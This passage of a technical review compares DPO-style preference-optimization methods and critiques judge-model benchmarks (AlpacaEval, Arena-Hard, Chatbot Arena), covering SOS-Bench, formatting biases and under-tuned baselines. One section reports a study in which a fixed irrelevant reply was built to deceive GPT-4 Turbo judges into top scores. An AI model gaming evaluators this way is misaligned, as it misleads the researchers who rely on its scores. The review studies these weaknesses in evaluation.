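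They also classified 19 papers on post-training by the evidence in their main text. Only one of the nine from 2022 and 2023 relied entirely on judge models, compared with seven of the ten from 2024. This is a rough count of papers the team happened to use, not a random sample. It ignores appendices, where SimPO's math losses appear, and it classifies KTO as judge-only even though that paper also has human votes and tests with answer keys.

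### How SOS-Bench defines alignment

Feuer and colleagues used the common principle that an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless, and replaced each quality with something that a test with an answer key can score. They count a model as more honest if it does better on world knowledge, more helpful if it follows instructions better, and more harmless if it does better on safety tests. They consider one model better aligned than another if it is better on all three.

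Their benchmark, SOS-Bench, combines 19 existing tests with 152,380 questions in total.

| Factor | Stands for | Questions | Largest tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| World knowledge | Honesty | 22,550 | MMLU-Pro (12,000), BIG-Bench Hard (6,750) |
| Instruction following | Helpfulness | 740 | IFEval (540), part of LiveBench (200) |
| Safety | Harmlessness | 129,090 | BBQ, on social bias (58,500), SaladBench (30,400) |

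### Judge scores against the three factors

The SOS-Bench paper first compared eight leading models on existing leaderboards. HELM and LiveBench, two collections of tests with answer keys, correlated at 0.94 with each other, but Arena-Hard correlated with them at only 0.40 and 0.51. The abstract describes this by saying that judge preferences "do not correlate" with concrete measures. That is too strong, because with eight models the 95% interval around 0.51 runs from about −0.3 to 0.9. Human votes on Chatbot Arena also correlated with HELM and LiveBench at only 0.68 and 0.65, so part of the gap comes from measuring preferences instead of correct answers, whether the judge is a person or GPT-4.

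The SOS-Bench results are more informative. For the models below, the team fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on each of three SFT datasets and measured each model before and after DPO on UltraFeedback. The margins of error are about ±0.5 for world knowledge, ±3.5 for instruction following and ±0.3 for safety.

| Training | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu mixture | 25.5 | 43.8 | 50.6 | 4.3% |
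| Tülu mixture, then DPO | 24.5 | 44.5 | 51.0 | 12.4% |
| Magpie | 23.6 | 36.6 | 43.9 | 18.0% |
| Magpie, then DPO | 21.8 | 38.5 | 48.9 | 40.8% |
| UltraChat | 23.2 | 41.4 | 47.9 | 9.2% |
| UltraChat, then DPO | 21.4 | 39.4 | 48.5 | 13.8% |

Magpie is a dataset of prompts and answers that a chat model generated by itself. The model trained on it scores lower than the one trained on the Tülu dataset on all three SOS-Bench factors, but has four times the Arena-Hard win rate. DPO doesn't change that order.

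DPO raised the win rate by 5 to 23 points and lowered world knowledge scores by 1 to 2 points. Its effect on instruction following was within the margin of error. Safety scores improved by 5 points for the Magpie model and by about half a point for the other two models.

Across a larger set of SFT models, dataset size was the strongest predictor of all three factors, and Arena-Hard was the only measure that did not follow the pattern. Feuer and colleagues concluded that SFT does more for alignment than preference optimization. But the comparison was uneven, because SFT came first and used 200,000 to 450,000 examples in the table above, while DPO started from an already trained model and used about 60,000 pairs, always from UltraFeedback. The team acknowledges that another preference dataset could change the result. It also took many of the SFT models from other developers, whose training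 settings are not always known.

### Style and correctness in the verdicts

Feuer and colleagues rewrote Arena-Hard's instructions to find out what the judges were rewarding. The judge had to compare the two answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style before giving an overall verdict. The instructions described good style as varied and creative, without unnecessary lists or generic introductions. Across models, and averaged over four judges, the overall score had a correlation of 0.999 with style, 0.96 with completeness, 0.88 with correctness, 0.73 with safety and 0.11 with conciseness.

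These correlations are weak evidence that style decides the verdict. The "correctness" score is only the judge's opinion, and a judge that prefers one answer for any reason may then rate it higher on everything. The paper's factor analysis supports this explanation, since a single underlying factor was about equally related to correctness, completeness and style.

In a second experiment, the team took the responses of its highest-scoring model, altered one aspect at a time, and measured how much each change lowered the model's Arena-Hard score, with GPT-4o mini as the judge.

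| Change to every answer | Share of the score lost |
|---|---|
| Repetitive vocabulary | 8% |
| One important fact made false | 13% |
| As short as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic and rude tone | 96% |

Feuer and colleagues take this as evidence that judges penalize unusual style far more than factual errors. But the changes differed in size. The sarcastic version was a complete rewrite meant to annoy the reader, and the short version left out useful tips and code comments. The false version had one altered statement. In the published example, the only change to a long plan for building a chatbot was advice to format data inconsistently instead of consistently. People might have missed that too, and the team did not test whether they would. Still, the 13% drop is worrying even without comparing it to the others, because a model could include an important falsehood in every answer and keep 87%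 of its score.

### Is this definition fairer?

SOS-Bench is a fairer test of the claims in those abstracts than a win rate is. If a paper claims more accurate or less harmful answers, tests of accuracy and harm can disprove the claim, and a judge's taste doesn't affect the result. Reporting three factors separately also shows when a model gets worse on one of them.

The names of the factors are harder to defend. Coding and competition math count toward "honesty", but a model that knows the truth can still say something else. Feuer and colleagues argue only that a model can't tell the truth without knowing it. "Helpfulness" rests on 740 questions, most of them from IFEval, whose word limits and similar constraints have little to do with whether an explanation is clear. The margins of error suggest that every question within a factor counts equally. If so, BBQ alone supplies 45% of the safety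 score. One of the safety tests, WMDP, gives credit for wrong answers to questions about dangerous subjects, so a model that knows less can score lower on honesty and higher on safety.

Requiring a model to win on all three factors also leaves many pairs of models unranked. DPO lowered the Magpie model's world knowledge score by 1.8 points and raised its safety score by 5. By this rule the model became neither better nor worse aligned, though many developers would accept that trade.

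Tests with answer keys also have technical problems. In one of the paper's checks, a Mistral model's LiveBench average was 14.1, 11.8 or 3.8, depending on which chat format the test used. SOS-Bench measures competence and safety well enough to catch false claims about them, but it isn't a neutral definition of alignment because it gives no weight to whether people like the answers, which is what a win rate is meant to measure.

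### A fixed reply with top scores

In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested a system that gives the same irrelevant reply to every prompt. A human judge would never prefer it, but GPT-4 Turbo scored it at or above the best verified models of the time.

| Benchmark | Fixed reply | Best verified model before October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 86.5% | 57.5% |
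| Arena-Hard | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench, first turn | 9.55 | 8.96 |

This shows that high scores, even on all three benchmarks, are not sufficient evidence of a good model. Length control did not help, because the reply is short and the correction raised its AlpacaEval 2 win rate above the raw 76.9%.

The result is not evidence that DPO, SimPO or any other published method gained its points this way. Zheng, Pang and colleagues designed their reply to deceive the judge, and anyone who read a few of the outputs would notice. They warn that a determined cheater could produce something less obvious. In honest research, the greater risk is that ordinary training unintentionally exploits a quirk of the judge.

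### Bold text, lists and emojis

One such quirk is a preference for formatting. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) took answers that had a certain feature and removed it, making 200 otherwise identical pairs for each feature. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with bold text 89.5% of the time, the one with lists 76%, and the ones with emojis or links 87% each. A judge that ignored formatting would choose each version about half the time. Some of this preference may be reasonable, because a list can make steps easier to follow and a link can be useful, though it is harder to see what an emoji adds.

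People share some of these preferences. In records of votes on ordinary answers, both humans and GPT-4 favored bold text and lists, and Zhang and colleagues report that GPT-4's preferences were typically stronger. Only GPT-4 favored emojis and links. The size of the gap between GPT-4 and human readers is uncertain because the answers in these records also differ in other ways, and the team did not show the stripped pairs to people.

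Preference training amplifies the habit. The team trained Llama 3 8B Instruct with DPO on its own answers, using a reward model to pick the best and worst of five, much as in SimPO's Instruct settings. The trained models used more bold text and lists on AlpacaEval's prompts than the starting model did, even when the team had first deleted every example with those features from the reward model's training data. Adding only 0.7% of pairs that favored bold text raised a reward model's preference for it from 57.5% to 88%.

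ArmoRM, the reward model that labeled the pairs for SimPO's best-known results, scored the version with bold text higher 98% of the time. The labeler and the benchmark's judge therefore both favored bold text, and length control does not remove that shared preference. This could have inflated every method's gain over the starting model, though not necessarily SimPO's lead over DPO.

### Chatbot Arena as the standard

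The developers of AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard cite agreement with Chatbot Arena's rankings as their main evidence of validity, so problems with Chatbot Arena also weaken the case for both benchmarks. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined records of about 2 million head-to-head battles from Chatbot Arena. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the site, and they disclose this.

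"The Leaderboard Illusion" mainly criticizes Chatbot Arena because a few companies could test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. To see how much this could help, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one small model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Each score has an uncertainty of about 20 points, so chance explains the difference, but a company that published only the higher score would still have gained four places. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

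Access to data was also unequal. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about 20% of Chatbot Arena's data, while 83 open-weight models together received 30%. To test the value of this data, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model three times, using the same number of steps but a different share of Chatbot Arena data each time. They then measured each version's win rate against Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on Arena-Hard's prompts.

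| Share of Chatbot Arena data | Win rate | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5 |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4 |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9 |

The win rate rose by 26 points, about five times SimPO's average gain over DPO, when only the training data changed. Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting because MMLU did not improve. The MMLU result is weak evidence of this, because MMLU was never good at detecting better chat, and a model trained on real users' requests may have become more useful to those users. But the experiment shows that a comparison between two methods can't establish which is better if one method's training data resembles the benchmark more closely than the other's.

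These problems have a limited effect on the published rank correlations, because moving a few models by a few places barely changes a correlation across dozens of them. If the leaderboard's errors were unrelated to the benchmarks' errors, they would make the benchmarks look worse than they are. Shared errors make the benchmarks look better than they are, which is more of a concern for Arena-Hard because it takes its prompts from the site.

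### Agreement across models and between close methods

The case for the benchmarks is strong when the models differ widely. In *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) report a rank correlation of about 0.95 between the benchmarks and Chatbot Arena. The benchmarks are also cheap to run, while collecting enough human votes on a new model can take weeks or months. Developers have also added corrections for length and later, in Arena-Hard v2.0, for style.

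Newer judge models also seem less biased toward long answers. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judge models and measured a verbosity bias below 0.011 in all of them, whereas papers in 2023 reported large effects. It also found that raw agreement figures overstate judges' performance beyond chance by 33 to 41 points. Some tricks for raising a model's score don't work. When Feuer and colleagues added references to a model's answers to make them look authoritative, its score fell by almost half.

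None of this settles whether the benchmarks can order two methods that are a few points apart. Suppose the models' true win rates vary with a standard deviation of S points, and the benchmark adds an independent error with a standard deviation of e. The correlation between true and measured win rates is

r = S / √(S² + e²)

With S = 15 and e = 3, r is 0.98, which matches the best published figures. But if two methods' true win rates differ by 2 points, the error in their difference has a standard deviation of 3√2, or 4.2 points, so the benchmark ranks them correctly only 68% of the time. The benchmark is equally accurate in both cases, but the models used to calculate r are much further apart.

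The numbers are invented, and the real situation could be better or worse. Two methods that start from the same model and train on the same pairs probably share much of the benchmark's error, which cancels when they are compared. The remaining error comes from differences between the methods, such as the length of their answers or their use of bold text. If the judge is biased about those features, adding prompts won't correct the ranking.

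Researchers who evaluate search systems have noticed the same problem. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) points out that adding more varied systems can raise a correlation even if the judge can't tell the best ones apart. It treats comparisons between variants of one system as a separate, open problem.

Gao and colleagues tested this on chat models. They used a version of Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that, without ties, equals

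τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

where C is the number of pairs that the benchmark and Chatbot Arena put in the same order and D the number they put in opposite orders. They counted only pairs whose Chatbot Arena ratings were within a chosen distance of each other, and left out pairs whose confidence intervals overlapped, so human voters could tell the remaining models apart. For close pairs, they report, the benchmarks' performance "declines sharply". They give the comparison of checkpoints fine-tuned from one pretrained model as a common use that this affects, although their own test used different models from the leaderboard.

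*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) comes closer to the case of a single model. It had judges compare good answers that all came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, and their verdicts were highly inconsistent. The inconsistency index was almost the same when the answers came from a Qwen model instead (0.386, compared with 0.388 for Gemini). Inconsistency is less harmful than bias because random errors average out over hundreds of prompts.

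The choice of judge also matters more than a single published correlation suggests. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five recent models judge 4,000 Chatbot Arena battles among nine systems, then compared each judge's ranking with the one from human votes on the same battles. The human votes gave a statistically significant winner for 23 pairs of systems. The last column shows how many of each judge's own significant verdicts on those pairs matched the human result.

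| Judge | Kendall's τ | Pairs in a different order, of 36 | Correct winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.89 | 2 | 22 of 23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.89 | 2 | 22 of 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.67 | 6 | 17 of 19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.67 | 6 | 15 of 17 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.17 | 15 | 7 of 14 |

The top two rows are some of the best recent evidence for judge models. But the 23 pairs were fairly easy, since people preferred the winner by about 60 to 40 or more. The larger Claude models agreed with voters less than the small one did, so a more capable judge isn't necessarily closer to human preferences, though it may be correct more often. Collecting more verdicts wouldn't fix a judge that matches human preferences poorly. With up to 100 verdicts per pair, GPT-6 Luna still failed to settle on the human winner in 16 of the 23 pairs.

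These systems were all different models. Feuer and colleagues provide a small test of several methods applied to one model. They started from Llama 3 8B with SFT on UltraChat and applied five kinds of preference optimization.

| Method | Arena-Hard | Instruction following | World knowledge | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPO | 15.7% | 38.6 | 21.3 | 48.5 |
| DPO | 13.8% | 39.4 | 21.4 | 46.8 |
| R-DPO | 13.6% | 39.6 | 21.7 | 47.4 |
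| ORPO | 11.5% | 42.9 | 23.6 | 43.1 |
| KTO | 10.6% | 42.4 | 22.1 | 47.4 |

The models' ranking by win rate is almost exactly the reverse of their ranking by instruction following. World knowledge shows a similar pattern, and safety shows none. Five models are limited evidence, especially when the instruction-following scores have margins of about 3.5 points. The paper also gives two different safety scores for the same DPO model, 46.8 in this table and 48.5 in the earlier comparison. Still, these rankings would be unlikely if a higher win rate reliably meant better instruction following.

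Human votes can show which of these models people would prefer, while scores against an answer key can't. But the human studies in the DPO and KTO papers each compared only one pair of preference-training methods.

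## Controlled comparisons: do the reported gains over DPO survive?

A controlled comparison applies several methods to the same model and data, with comparable tuning, so that only the method differs. Researchers who introduce a DPO variant usually attempt this, but they have a stake in their own method. Since 2024, several teams have compared many variants at once. Some measured win rates and others measured accuracy on math problems instead, which is one reason their conclusions differ.

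### Adding the variants' components to DPO one at a time

Many variants share parts. For example, ORPO and SimPO both divide an answer's log-probability by its length. *RainbowPO* (ICLR 2025) says the literature had overlooked this connection. It sorts the differences between about ten methods into seven components, adds these components to DPO singly and in combination, and builds a new method from the ones that helped.

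They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for three epochs on pairs made the same way as SimPO's later ones, with ArmoRM as the labeler. They evaluated only on AlpacaEval 2, using both the usual GPT-4 Turbo judge and Llama 3 70B. The table shows how much each component changed DPO's LC win rate, in points.

| Component added to DPO | What it changes | GPT-4 Turbo | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length normalization | divides each log ratio by the answer's length | +2.4 | +3.6 |
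| Rejection sampling | selects training answers closer to those of an ideal model | +1.0 | +1.1 |
| Constant margin | demands a fixed lead for the preferred answer, as in SimPO | −0.2 | +1.2 |
| Contextual scaling | weights each pair by how certain the starting model is about its tokens | −0.7 | +2.3 |
| Mixed reference | blends DPO's reference model with SimPO's constant margin | −1.7 | +2.9 |
| Square loss | replaces DPO's logistic curve with IPO's | −2.4 | +0.4 |

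For four of the six components, the direction of the effect differs between the two judges. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, the difference between two LC win rates has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so only length normalization shows a clear gain. That gain depends on the length correction, because the raw win rate rose by only 0.1 points while the answers became about 10% shorter.

The mixed reference is the paper's own contribution. Write Δ for the gap between the average log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers, under either the trained model or the reference model. The loss is then

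L = −average of log σ( β·Δ_π − α·β·Δ_ref − (1 − α)·γ )

With α = 1 this is length-normalized DPO, and with α = 0 it is SimPO. The best value the team found was 0.25, which keeps a quarter of DPO's margin for each pair and takes the rest from SimPO's constant.

The finished method combines length normalization, the mixed reference and contextual scaling. Adding them in turn raised the LC win rate from 41.9% to 44.3%, 47.5% and then 51.7%. About 1 point of the last increase came from adjusting the warm-up, the early part of training when the learning rate rises, which is separate from the loss. The other 3.1 points came from contextual scaling, although it had lowered the win rate when added to DPO alone.

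Its contribution evidently depends on what else is in the loss, and the same seems true of the mixed reference. Adding the mixed reference to length-normalized DPO raised the score by 3.2 points, but removing it from the finished method lowered the score by only 1.1, and the version without it did slightly better under the Llama judge.

*RainbowPO* left out an SFT term because adding it to length-normalized DPO lowered the length-controlled win rate by 4.4 points. Meng and colleagues had found a similar drop when they added an SFT term to SimPO, but the GSM8K score rose by 8 points. *RainbowPO* uses a single benchmark and has no math test, so its findings about which components are "effective" apply only to what a judge model prefers.

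### Eight methods with a common search

*The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov et al., 2025) compares eight existing methods without proposing a new one. DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO are pairwise, meaning their loss depends on the gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers. The other four, APO-Zero, NCA, Cal-DPO and ASFT, are pointwise. They push the preferred answer's score up and the rejected answer's score down independently of each other.

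For chat, the team trained Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B with SFT on UltraChat and then with preference optimization on UltraFeedback. They planned to try at least six values of β and four learning rates for each method. The whole project used about 651 GPU-days. On the 8B model, the search favored DPO, which got 18 combinations while SimPO got only seven, because the team fixed SimPO's learning rate and the ratio of γ to β. In the SimPO paper, the imbalance had favored SimPO.

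ORPO and ASFT needed more than tuning, because their original versions combine SFT and preference optimization in one stage and have no β. In a preliminary experiment on the 8B model, Gorbatovski and colleagues moved SFT into a separate stage and kept only the preference term of ORPO's loss. This raised ORPO's LC win rate from 14.8% to 24.1%, closing its gap with DPO, which scored 23.4%. In the main setup, adding and tuning a β gave ORPO another 3.5 points and ASFT 8.3.

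The team also trained Qwen 2.5 models on math, where answers are graded against a key instead of by a judge. The math columns below give average accuracy over six tests.

| Method | Type | Arena-Hard, Llama 3.1 8B | Math, Qwen 2.5 7B | Math, Qwen 2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | | 2.6% | 22.2 | 24.0 |
| DPO | pairwise | 19.0% | 30.2 | 32.8 |
| IPO | pairwise | 19.1% | 30.0 | 32.3 |
| SimPO | pairwise | 21.5% | 28.9 | 31.5 |
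| ORPO | pairwise | 20.9% | 29.7 | 32.8 |
| APO-Zero | pointwise | 17.3% | 28.4 | 30.8 |
| NCA | pointwise | 15.1% | 28.6 | 30.8 |
| Cal-DPO | pointwise | 15.2% | 29.4 | 31.0 |
| ASFT | pointwise | 13.5% | 29.0 | 30.8 |

DPO raised the Arena-Hard win rate by 16.4 points, and SimPO, the best variant, added another 2.5. The 95% intervals of DPO and SimPO overlap, and Arena-Hard v0.1 does not correct for length, but SimPO's lead may be real because it also had the highest Arena-Hard score on Mistral. On math, no variant beat DPO by a meaningful margin, and SimPO was the weakest pairwise method at both model sizes.

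Gorbatovski and colleagues conclude that after tuning, all methods perform "similarly or worse than DPO". This is a fair summary of the math results. For chat, they treat gaps of about 2 points as ties, which is reasonable given the intervals, but many papers on new methods report gains of about that size.

The difference between pairwise and pointwise methods is easier to see. On the 8B model, every pairwise method beat every pointwise one on all the chat measures. Eight methods can be split into two groups of four in 70 ways, so the chance of getting this most extreme split at random is 1/70, or 0.014, the lowest value such a test can give. The 3B results were mixed, and on summaries of Reddit posts seven of the eight methods won between 90% and 93% of comparisons, too close to separate with 500 samples.

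Methods in the two groups also differ in other ways, so the team tested two more scoring formulas, each with both a pairwise and a pointwise loss. On the 14B math model, the pairwise version scored 2.4 points higher with one formula and 0.9 higher with the other. The team hypothesizes that a pointwise loss uses some of the model's capacity to raise or lower all the scores for a prompt together, which does not affect a pairwise loss. They support this with simulations on very small networks and a statistical analysis of real data.

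This finding favors DPO. It identifies a design choice that seems to matter, and DPO already had the better version in 2023.

### Earlier evidence on data and algorithms

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared the effects of changing the preference data, the algorithm, the reward model and the prompts used during PPO. Better data made the largest difference, improving instruction following and truthfulness by up to 8%. The choice between DPO and PPO, two very different algorithms, came second, with PPO ahead by up to 2.5% on math and 1.2% in general domains. Larger reward models helped mainly with math, and additional prompts mattered least. The comparison doesn't cover DPO's many variants.

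Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger comparison in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, with 17 algorithms and about 3,500 training runs. That is an average of about 200 runs per algorithm, many more than in a typical methods paper. But as Li (2026) points out in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, all the runs used models of one size, so they cannot show whether the ranking changes as models get larger.

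### Twenty losses on grade-school math

Li's own study, a single-author preprint from March 2026, repeats its training runs and corrects for testing many methods at once, which most research on variants does not do. Li compared 20 losses, DPO included, by training Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct five times with each. The training pairs came from the model's own attempts at GSM8K's training problems, and the score was accuracy on the 1,319 test problems. Each run took less than half an hour on one GPU, and Li puts the cost of the whole project, about 240 runs, at roughly $705.

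| Loss | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation over 5 runs | Difference from DPO | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.9% | 0.6 | +4.1 | 0.013 |
| DPOP | 53.6% | 1.8 | +3.9 | 0.019 |
| SPPO | 52.6% | 1.5 | +2.8 | 0.052 |
| IPO | 52.4% | 0.8 | +2.6 | 0.061 |
| KTO | 50.5% | 2.1 | +0.7 | 0.62 |
| DPO | 49.8% | 2.3 | | |
| AlphaPO | 41.7% | 5.1 | −8.1 | 0.020 |
| SimPO | 38.2% | 2.1 | −11.5 | below 0.0001 |

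(The other 12 losses fall between IPO and AlphaPO.)

With 19 comparisons at the usual threshold of 0.05, there is a good chance that at least one would look significant by luck (62% if the comparisons were independent). Li therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of comparisons and gives 0.0026. Only SimPO differs significantly from DPO at that threshold, and it does worse. ORPO's lead of 4.1 points would have counted as significant in a paper that tested only ORPO. Here it would not have been significant even under a milder correction that limits the expected share of false discoveries.

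Li concludes that practitioners can safely use ordinary DPO and that changes to the loss are worth about 1 point. Five runs per method are too few to support such a strong claim. Li states that the design had an 80% chance of detecting differences of 1 point or more. With run-to-run variation like DPO's, the true difference would have to be about 8 points to give that chance at the corrected threshold, and about 4.6 points without any correction. A study like this would usually miss an improvement as large as the one SimPO reported over DPO.

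The 95% confidence interval for ORPO's gain over DPO, before correction, runs from about 1 to 7 points. In a separate set of runs at the same size, IPO led DPO by 3.2 points, and each of the three IPO runs beat all three DPO runs. Some of these loss functions may well be a few points better than DPO on this task.

After the experiments, Li found that the software had not passed the random seed to the component that orders the training data. Runs with different seeds therefore used the same examples in the same order and often produced identical models. For example, DPO at 1.5 billion parameters scored exactly 51.18% with all three seeds. Li fixed the fault and retrained the main methods at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. The separate IPO result above comes from these corrected runs.

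The fault also affects the comparison of 20 losses. According to the paper's appendix, for 12 of them, all five seeds ended training with identical loss values, which Li attributes to the same problem. Yet the results table reports a nonzero spread in accuracy for all 20. This is hard to reconcile with the identical losses, because identical models that always choose the most likely token should get the same score each time. The accuracies may come from different runs than the recorded losses, or the evaluation may have added variation. If most of the methods had only one distinct training run each, their p-values mean little.

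Li says that each variant used its published default settings, with β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5 for SimPO. But Meng and colleagues used β = 2 and γ = 1 for one of their Llama 3 models and, according to Gorbatovski and colleagues, recommended a γ/β ratio of 0.5. Li's ratio is 5, so a pair reaches the target margin only when a typical token of the preferred answer is about 150 times as probable as a typical token of the rejected one, compared with 1.65 times at the recommended ratio.

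These settings also largely disable the mechanism that reduces a pair's influence once the model ranks it correctly. In SimPO's loss, that influence is proportional to σ(γ − βΔ). As Δ grows from 0 to 1, it falls from 0.73 to 0.27 with β = 2 and γ = 1, but only from 0.62 to 0.60 with Li's settings. Nearly every pair therefore keeps about as much influence as it had at the start. When unlikelihood training produced meaningless text, Rafailov and colleagues blamed the lack of such a weighting.

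Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned SimPO for math on larger Qwen 2.5 models. The best β was 20, the highest value they tried, and SimPO came within 1.3 points of DPO. SimPO's last place in Li's table therefore looks more like a result of poor settings than of the method itself.

With the same β and γ, SimPO went from last at 1.5 billion parameters to first at 7 billion, where it scored 85.8% and DPO scored 83.9%. Li presents this as evidence that rankings depend on scale, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The 7B runs predate the fix, and the scores for SimPO and DPO did not vary between seeds, so there is effectively one run of each. Li also trained the 7B models with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. LoRA made little difference at 3 billion parameters, but Li had no full training run at 7 billion to compare with.

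The scoring rule matters even more. The scores above require the answer to appear in a prescribed format. Under a more flexible rule for finding the answer, SimPO scores 81.0% and DPO 85.0%, so SimPO's 2-point lead becomes a 4-point deficit. Li reports both scores and attributes the reversal to SimPO's better formatting, which is plausible. If that is right, the experiment shows that SimPO learned the format at 7 billion parameters but provides little evidence about which method solves more problems.

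Formatting also inflates the roughly 50-point effect that Li attributes to scale. The untrained 3B model scores 10.7% under the strict rule and 62.9% under the flexible one. Comparing 50 points for scale with 1 point for the choice of loss function therefore exaggerates the difference, although larger models are certainly better at math.

Even a flawless version of this study could not refute a reported gain in win rate, because a judge model may reward a clearer explanation or a better tone, which GSM8K does not measure. The study can test the broader claim that a new loss makes models better in general. In Li's other results, whatever the models learned about grade-school problems did not carry over to other tests. On MATH, five methods trained on GSM8K problems scored between 26.5% and 27.0%. On three general reasoning tests, none moved the average by more than 0.3 points from the starting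 model.

### How an under-tuned baseline creates a gain

Suppose a paper reports the best result of a new method next to a DPO result that more tuning would have improved. The apparent gain has two parts:

apparent gain = (best new − best DPO) + (best DPO − reported DPO)

A reported gain over DPO combines the difference between the methods with the effect of tuning that DPO did not get. A results table doesn't show how large the tuning effect is. *RainbowPO* includes several versions of DPO and SimPO trained on the same pairs, so we can estimate both.

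| Training | LC win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, one epoch | 38.0% | 37.4% |
| DPO, three epochs | 41.9% | 42.3% |
| DPO, three epochs, adjusted warm-up | 43.7% | 43.9% |
| SimPO, one epoch | 48.0% | 41.2% |
| SimPO, three epochs, further tuning | 48.4% | 44.6% |
| RainbowPO, three epochs | 51.7% | 47.9% |

The best SimPO leads one-epoch DPO by 10.5 points in LC win rate, but its lead over the best DPO is 4.8 points. The other 5.7 points come from not tuning DPO. In raw win rate, the lead falls from 7.2 points to only 0.6 when SimPO is compared with the best DPO.

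This can happen unintentionally, even when every method gets the same amount of training. A shared limit of one epoch, which the SimPO paper used, favored SimPO in these experiments because DPO gained several points from longer training while SimPO gained almost nothing. *RainbowPO* also reports that ORPO's LC win rate after one epoch was 22.9%, the same as the starting model's, although Gorbatovski and colleagues later made ORPO competitive with DPO by changing its training procedure.

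In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) examined how much DPO's settings can matter. They used DPO with many combinations of learning rate and β to train five Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and three Llama models. They evaluated the trained models on four chat benchmarks and seven tests with answer keys.

On the 4B model, the best and worst settings for ordinary DPO were about 295 Elo points apart, on a scale where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. At that gap, the better model would win 84.5% of direct comparisons. DPO's gain over the SFT model was 176 points, so the choice of settings could matter more than preference training itself, and the worst settings left the model rated below the SFT model. A researcher could therefore present DPO with good settings as a new method, compare it with DPO with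 bad settings, and report a large improvement.

Copying settings from an earlier paper is common and can be almost as bad as using the worst settings in a grid. Mahadik and colleagues measured this with a regret score, which is 0 for the best setting in a group and 1 for the worst. They took the best of nine settings for Dolci, the preference data from Ai2's Olmo 3 project, and applied it to UltraFeedback. Averaged over all the benchmarks, the regret was 0 for the smallest model, 0.67 at 4 billion parameters, and 1 at both 8 and 14 billion, where Dolci's best setting was the worst of the nine for UltraFeedback.

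Zephyr's β of 0.1, which other projects reused, has the same problem. In the comparison by Gorbatovski and colleagues, the best β for DPO was 0.003 on Llama 3.1 8B, about one-thirtieth of Zephyr's value, and 0.005 on Mistral 7B.

### What to tune on

Researchers also need a measure for choosing the settings. Validation loss, the DPO loss on pairs held out of training, takes almost no compute to measure, but it was a poor guide in the study by Mahadik and colleagues. Choosing the setting with the lowest validation loss gave an average regret of 0.62 on the chat benchmarks, and for the smallest model that setting was the worst of all.

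The chat benchmarks (Elo ratings, Arena-Hard, MT-Bench and length-controlled AlpacaEval 2) were more useful than the tests with answer keys because their rankings of the settings agreed more. The average rank correlation between two chat benchmarks, over the settings for one model, ranged from 0.47 to 0.84 depending on the model's size, compared with −0.10 to 0.27 for the tests with answer keys. Replacing the Qwen judge with Google's Gemma 4 hardly changed the combined chat ranking for models of 1.7 billion parameters or more, with correlations of at least 0.90. At 0.6 billion parameters, the two judges' rankings had a correlation of −0.27, so chat scores are a poor way to compare settings for very small models.

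This supports the use of win rates, because it shows they can distinguish between versions of one model when the settings differ enough. That is closer to what researchers need to support a new method than a correlation across a whole leaderboard. But agreement between the chat benchmarks doesn't show that they measure quality, as Mahadik and colleagues acknowledge. The same judge scored all four in the main analysis, and two judges can share a bias. Tests of science, math and instruction following measure different abilities, so it is unsurprising that different settings do best on them.

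The best learning rate can depend heavily on the measure used to choose it. The 4B model did best on the chat benchmarks with a learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁷, but on the tests with answer keys it did best with 2 × 10⁻⁶, five times higher. Meng and colleagues had found the opposite pattern with SimPO, where the higher learning rate gave better results on chat and worse results on math. Neither result gives a general rule, but in both cases tuning on chat scores alone would have hidden worse performance on the other tests.

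Good tuning need not take a lot of compute. After about 30% of training, the overall ranking of settings already correlated with the final ranking at 0.63 to 0.90, so a team could start many DPO runs, drop the weak ones early and finish the rest. However, the study has only one training run per setting, so some of the differences between neighboring settings are noise. It also tested only DPO, and the variants may be more or less sensitive to their settings.

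### Which gains remain

In *RainbowPO*, tuning explains most of SimPO's lead over DPO in raw win rate. It probably also explains SimPO's last place in Li's table. It explains much of the gap between ORPO and DPO as well, if tuning includes giving ORPO a separate SFT stage. Correcting for missing tuning doesn't always shrink a reported gain, because the missing tuning sometimes hurt the variant instead of DPO.

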